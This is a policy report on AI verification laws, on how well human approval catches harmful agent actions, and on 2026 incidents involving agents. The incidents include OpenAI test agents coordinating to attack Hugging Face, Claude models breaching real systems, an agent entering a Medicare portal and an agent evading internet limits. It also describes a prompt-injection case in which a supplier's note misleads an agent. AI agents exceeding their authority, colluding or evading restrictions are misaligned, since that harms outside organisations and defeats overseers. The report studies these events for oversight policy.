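An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government recognises as competent to check AI systems. It resembles Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, but its power depends entirely on the legal effect of its findings. California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, shows how much that effect can change while a bill is before a legislature. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, as the bill's source.

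The first AI version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given civil immunity for harm the AI caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version replaced that immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In both versions, the private bodies could withdraw a certificate.

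Suppose certified software steered a forklift into a warehouse worker, and she sued the developer. Under the first version of the bill, the certificate would have defeated her claim. Under the second, she could still have won by proving that the developer was careless. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the enacted law makes an audit that meets a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," her case.

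The first version of the law would have given verifiers real influence over which actions need a human. If a verifier had insisted that a person approve every forklift movement near workers, a developer that refused would have risked losing its immunity. But workers would have depended on a private body's judgement, and the developer would have had less reason to fix a danger that the verifier had missed. The final law avoids this problem by giving verifiers much less power.

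California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation. It must consider each applicant's expertise and independence, and its procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must take account of conflicts of interest. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The companies they assess may pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result.

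SB 813 expressly doesn't require a company to hire one of these organisations, or to undergo an audit, before it develops or operates an AI system. Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the framework voluntary. A verifier can decide how to measure the risk of an agent that issues refunds, and can report that the shop's $5,000 limit is too high, but the shop may ignore the report.

An insurer could change that by refusing to cover shops that ignore a verifier's advice. It would also have a reason to choose a competent verifier, at least for the losses it covers.

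On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates the people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law, whether or not they are verification organisations. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not assess a system that it materially helped to design or operate, or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its evidence for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

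The auditor's report to the assessed company must describe any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose what the auditor couldn't examine. The state can remove bad auditors from the register, but the law doesn't let auditors stop an AI system, take it off the market, limit what it does or require human approval.

AB 1405 could still matter if another law specifies which AI actions need a human. Once SB 947 takes effect, an employer might hire an auditor to check whether managers really corroborate the software's recommendations before firing people. The auditor could report that they don't, but the legislature would have made the rule.

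### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring some audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The requirement covers companies that develop models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They will need an annual audit from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The furniture shop and its software firm almost certainly fall outside the law.

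The Act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

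Shavell's analysis most strongly favours public rules for these losses, because few companies could pay for them. Yet under the Act, developers write much of the rule themselves. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies before releasing a model, and how it responds to serious incidents. The auditor then judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following that framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards."

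Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a person will approve every command its agent sends to an electricity network. The auditor can ask for the records, and must report a material deviation if the agent has been sending commands without approval. Without that promise, the auditor has much less to check, so a developer that worries about bad audits has a reason to promise less. The Act limits this by requiring the framework to cover specific subjects, and by making the developer publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If the developer dropped the human check, customers and legislators could at least see the change.

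The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to implement the framework. The report must explain each material deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

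| Law | Who must have an audit | What the verifier judges | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The risks of an AI system | A court may consider the audit in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, unless another law requires it | The controls a company needs to comply with state law | The company receives suggested fixes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act | The public sees a redacted report, and the attorney general can sue |

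None of the three laws lets a verifier decide which AI actions need a human. Illinois comes closest to giving its auditors influence, because the public sees their findings and the state can act on them. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If following its own framework would cost that company $10 million a year, the penalty alone wouldn't justify the expense, so the Act depends heavily on how much developers fear bad publicity.

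## Does human approval make risky actions safer?

Requiring human approval prevents harm only if the human rejects the bad actions. In the furniture shop's case, a $2 review was worth its cost when the possible loss exceeded $4,000, assuming the reviewer caught half of the agent's errors. If she catches only 14%, the possible loss must exceed about $14,000.

Who should decide depends partly on the percentage of harmful actions that human reviewers stop. Suppose a law requires a company's employees to review 10,000 actions, 100 of which would do harm. If they stop 14 of those, the other 86 go ahead, and the company can blame the employees who approved them. Builders who want to replace human approval with automated checks need software that catches more harmful actions than people do. An insurer needs to know the percentage before it offers a discount for human approval.

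### One dangerous command

The largest test so far comes from Anthropic, which used it to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.)

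The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

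Anthropic sells Claude Code and says that teams using auto mode get more done, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were paid to finish a session in a test environment, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that nothing there could hurt anyone. A developer with her own files at stake would probably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual, and the command was meant to be easy to recognise. Even if real developers caught three times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would still miss 59%, and the classifier would catch more than twice as many as those developers.

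Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a check that refused everything would score 100%. In real use, auto mode blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji, Li and colleagues in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). But the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed a much larger share of risky actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which they attribute to the different workload.

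### Real sessions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but the figure proves little alone, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because it shows they are willing to say no when they have something they can judge. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

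Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for how much harm it did and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scored at 7 out of 10 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

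Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the comparison is fair only if the safety systems flag sessions the same way in both modes. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 10,000 sessions of each kind would contain about six serious cases with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand, so manual sessions may offer more chances to damage a live database. But the gap appeared at every level of severity, so riskier work is less likely to explain all of it. The experiment is still much better evidence than the production data.

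Independent research also suggests that developers often approve agent actions without close review, though much of it relies on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

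Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long developers had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than other developers with six of the seven types of action.

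This finding weakens the hope that high stakes will keep reviewers alert. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they looked harder at riskier requests. Both findings can be true, because the survey compared developers with each other, while the interviewees compared their own requests. The survey also suggests that developers review riskier requests more closely. Only 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. People may well focus their attention on the riskiest requests and still have too little of it. In a study of 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight.

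*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on blanket approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code inside to run.

### Reviewers who look and still agree

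Automation bias affects people who do read the request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in aviation and in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly wrong AI suggestions can sway human reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even long practice evidently doesn't fully protect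 a reviewer. Hospitals are unlikely to see the same numbers, because a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust quickly.

More recent trials with professionals have had better results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI tool's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

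When doctors abandoned a right answer, it was usually because of a citation. If the tool was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor held firm in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the tool, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a careful person answering an approval prompt may be more likely to approve a bad action if the agent gives a plausible justification for it.

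Pathologists did better in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

These trials mostly test whether an AI tool makes a doctor more accurate. Whether a doctor makes the AI safer matters more for deciding which AI actions need a human, and the evidence for that is weaker. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but didn't clearly beat the AI alone. Similarly, in Chanda and colleagues' study, the tool's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, while doctors using the tool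 were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study.

Reviewers may also get worse with time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. An employee who hasn't assessed a damaged kitchen herself for two years will find it harder to spot a claim that the furniture shop's agent got wrong. Much of the evidence for this comes from other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, so it is still unclear how fast it happens to people who approve agents' actions.

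### Where the blame goes

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after failing to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people who passively watch a mostly reliable system get distracted, and that a company can predict this. The driver still bears some blame, since she could have watched the road, but punishing her doesn't fix a job that most people would eventually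 do badly.

Social workers who use software to assess families can be in a worse position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, or for discrimination if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate. Htin argues that a law can create the same trap by requiring oversight that nobody could reliably perform. A company then breaches its duty just by operating the system, and the reviewer is the obvious person to blame.

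In 2022 Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Worse, he argued, the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because it reassures the public and lets both agency and vendor avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it.

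Human review that stops 14% of harmful actions is better than no check at all, as long as the reviewer's presence doesn't make everyone else less careful. Supporters of mandates could cite this, but it is a weak argument for requiring a person in place of software that catches more.

Green's proposal also suggests a better rule than simply requiring human approval. A regulator or insurer could ask a company to plant requests it knows are bad among those its reviewers check, much as Anthropic did, and report how many the reviewers stop. With 100 planted requests, the company would know the share its reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points. If nearly all of them missed a certain kind of bad request, it would then be harder to blame one employee for missing it.

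### Fewer requests, better explained

Reviewers do better when they can see what an action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and asking permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

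Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave four groups different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
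| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last gain, from the log to the stated consequence, could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Reviewers also took twice as long when the prompt spelled out the consequence as when it gave the short description. A reviewer who spends about 27 minutes a day on 100 short prompts could consider about 49 of the fuller ones in that time. A company that wants better-informed approvals without paying for more employee time therefore has to request fewer of them.

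Better displays don't always help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft that tested how well people check an agent that browses the web. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and they got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. A redesigned display later helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that merely listing an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

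Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't help by itself either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the seven.

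Participants in both groups decided about all seven of those actions themselves, so the study shows only that removing some safe requests didn't make people stricter about the rest. It also provides little evidence about fatigue, because the whole task needed little more than two minutes of decisions. Participants blocked far more than people did in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language and unwanted actions were common. The comparison is rough because most of these actions were mild and some participants may have welcomed them.

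In a third group, participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group did worst, blocking about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times in three. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups. These results weaken the builders' argument that users who dislike the default can set better boundaries themselves, at least for people who aren't programmers.

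The evidence favours having people approve only a few actions, ones whose consequences they can understand and check, and using automated checks for everything else. For the furniture shop, that might mean an employee who reviews four large refunds a day, each with the photographs, the customer's earlier claims and the total the agent has paid out that week. She should be able to call the customer before deciding. Nobody has tested that exact arrangement over months of real work, so the shop should measure how many bad refunds she catches.

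### A human for other reasons

A human can do more than catch errors. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have identified several other jobs, including slowing a process down, keeping it going when the machine fails, giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. Sometimes the human is only a "warm body", there so that the company can say a person was involved. When a law requires a human but doesn't specify the job, companies will often provide only a warm body.

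Each of these purposes needs a different arrangement. If the purpose is to slow a decision down, for instance, the human should do some work before seeing the machine's answer. An "approve" button does almost the opposite, because it lets the human accept the answer without doing that work. Htin describes a sentencing system in which judges would write down their reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score, then reconcile the two if they differed.

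Only someone with the power to change the outcome can be accountable for it, and the employee who clicks yes on a refund doesn't have that power. A manager who can change the $500 limit, hire a second reviewer or replace the agent could answer for the number of bad refunds each month without reviewing individual refunds. Naming her as responsible also makes it harder for the company to blame the employee.

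Of the reasons to require a human that don't depend on accuracy, the strongest is the right to be heard. If software recommends firing a warehouse worker for repeated lateness, she may want to tell someone that her bus route changed in March, and to have that person consider it and explain the decision. She needs this hearing before she loses her wages, whereas a customer refused a refund can usually be heard afterwards, because the shop can still pay. The reviewer has to listen to the worker and be free to disagree with the software. But an employer can meet a duty to corroborate the software's output, like the one in SB 947, without anyone speaking to her.

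## Can builders be trusted with risks that others bear?

The case for letting builders decide rests on how well they know their agents. But builders also compete to release more capable agents sooner, and strangers bear much of the harm when an agent goes wrong. People harmed by an agent that a distant company was testing had no say in what it could do without human approval, and they may not know which company to complain to.

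Critics make three complaints about builders, and each has a different remedy. If builders don't know enough about what their agents will do, they need better monitoring and outside experts. If they know enough but gain too little from preventing harm, somebody has to make harm more expensive for them or hold their competitors to the same rule. If nobody can make them answer for a bad decision, an outside authority needs the power to inspect, penalise or stop them.

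### Harm to strangers in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the limits on the test and meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

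No human directed the attack. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

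In the third case, in June, an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. The agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

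| Who was harmed | Who set the limits | Who noticed first | When the breach began | When the builder gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11 July | By 21 July |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic | April, for the earliest | 27 July |
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | 19 June, Australian time | 10 September |

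None of these organisations had agreed to take part. The known damage was modest, though, and the agents ran without the safeguards that the companies put on their public products. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often the furniture shop's agent would break into something, but better evidence of how builders behave when they alone decide how much supervision an agent needs.

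### Warnings that reached the wrong people

These cases only partly support the complaint that builders lack knowledge. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents caused an outage, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't grasp what the earlier signs meant. They fixed the immediate fault and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

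Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. An outside regulator or insurer without those records couldn't have found the breaches so fast. But the evidence of the earliest breach had been available to Anthropic since April, and it went looking only after a competitor was embarrassed.

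Both companies had the information but failed to look at it or to pass it to someone who could act. A second group with access to the same records and no stake in finishing the test on time might fix that, though moving the decision to a party that knows less would not solve the problem.

METR's investigation shows that such a group can achieve a lot, but that much depends on its terms. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. However, OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training, which might have shown why nobody acted on the warnings. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

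METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments, but took no payment. It also disclosed that it relies on good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. An inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't need an invitation. These concerns affected METR's judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

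According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether a particular training run had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such a scheme credible. The letter calls for evaluators to control what they write, disclose the terms of their access, and take no payment that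 depends on their findings. It also says no AI company should own them or do other significant business with them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in categories fixed beforehand, such as user data and model design.

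OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Both organisations expect to publish, and Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

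Only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standard for this work exists yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague.

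Access to staff matters because the warnings of late May reached some employees but not the leaders who needed them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says their former colleagues have become afraid to talk. If so, evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

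Embedded evaluators can tell the company and the public that an agent needs closer supervision, but the company still decides whether to provide it.

### Pauses and the pressure to end them

Builders have shown more restraint since July than greed alone would predict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI acknowledged significant cost and delays to its research. It also changed who can halt an agent. When the most serious alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

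In September an OpenAI agent in training got round its internet restrictions again. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

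The shelved release is the strongest evidence for trusting builders, because OpenAI gave up sales of a new product on the basis of its own tests. But customers also dislike agents that exceed their authority, so the decision protected OpenAI's business as well as third parties. OpenAI was also under exceptional scrutiny at the time. The company's summer pause began after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. These decisions show that builders will make real sacrifices when the public is watching, but they can't show what the same companies would do with little public attention and a competitor a month ahead.

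Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this commitment in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every builder adopted the same condition, two companies that were level would both keep going, so the promise would not bind either of them when competition was closest.

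This supports the complaint about incentives, at least for precautions that would make a company lose its position, but it doesn't explain everything that went wrong. OpenAI removed some safeguards from its hacking tests to measure what its models could do. It could have monitored the models' reasoning without spoiling the measurement, and it now requires this for such tests. Perhaps the company thought the benefit of monitoring was too small to justify the cost, or trusted the closed test environment too much. The published accounts don't show which.

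If competition is the problem, the remedy is a rule that binds competitors too. Companies can't easily agree on one themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. A law avoids that difficulty. OpenAI called for one on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

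A company that asks for regulation may hope to influence it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports both his warning and the FTC's investigation of several leading AI companies. His suspicion is a reason to examine what a proposed law would require of a small competitor. It is a weak argument against a duty to monitor hacking tests, because that duty wouldn't apply to a company that doesn't run them.

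### Who can make a builder answer

The Medicare case most clearly supports the complaint about accountability. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of agent runs. It told the government 29 days later, by emailing a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. The difficulty of finding the breach among so many runs explains much of the delay before August, but not the month that followed.

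The government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also asked why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

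If OpenAI had been required to notify a named official within 72 hours of documenting the breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The main new commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an unenforceable agreement that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed with the Trump administration on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls that keep models from hacking or reaching systems unexpectedly, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. These steps address the July failures quite directly, but the accord says only that turning them into law may make sense "over time".

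The companies have since accepted some deadlines, which make it easier to see whether they have kept their word. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is a good one when companies choose their own auditors.

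Courts and existing agencies can provide some of the missing enforcement. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet ruled on that claim. Even if California wins, victims can sue only if they know who harmed them, and the organisations in Anthropic's tests would have struggled to find out without Anthropic's help.

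To hold builders accountable before the next incident, someone else would need a say in whether risky work continues. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, days before the attack, and its largest training run in August, both on its own judgement. A law could let builders run tests freely until an agent harms an outsider, then require them to get a public authority's agreement before resuming similar work. The authority could rely on evaluators like METR for the technical work. Companies would lose weeks, perhaps months, and some would have a new reason to hide a breach that nobody else had noticed, so the penalty for concealment would have to be worse than the delay.

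## Can insurers measure and carry the risk?

An insurer could make careless supervision expensive for a builder or a furniture shop without waiting for a new law. To do so, it must be able to estimate what an agent's mistakes will cost and pay the claims even if one fault hits thousands of customers at once. Many insurers aren't confident that they can do either, and have asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

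### Nine tests of an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
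|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Without thorough testing, nobody can tell chance failures from systematic ones |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer can afford | Faulty code, or a failure in health care or finance, could cause enormous losses |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per claim | Costs can be high and vary greatly between uses |
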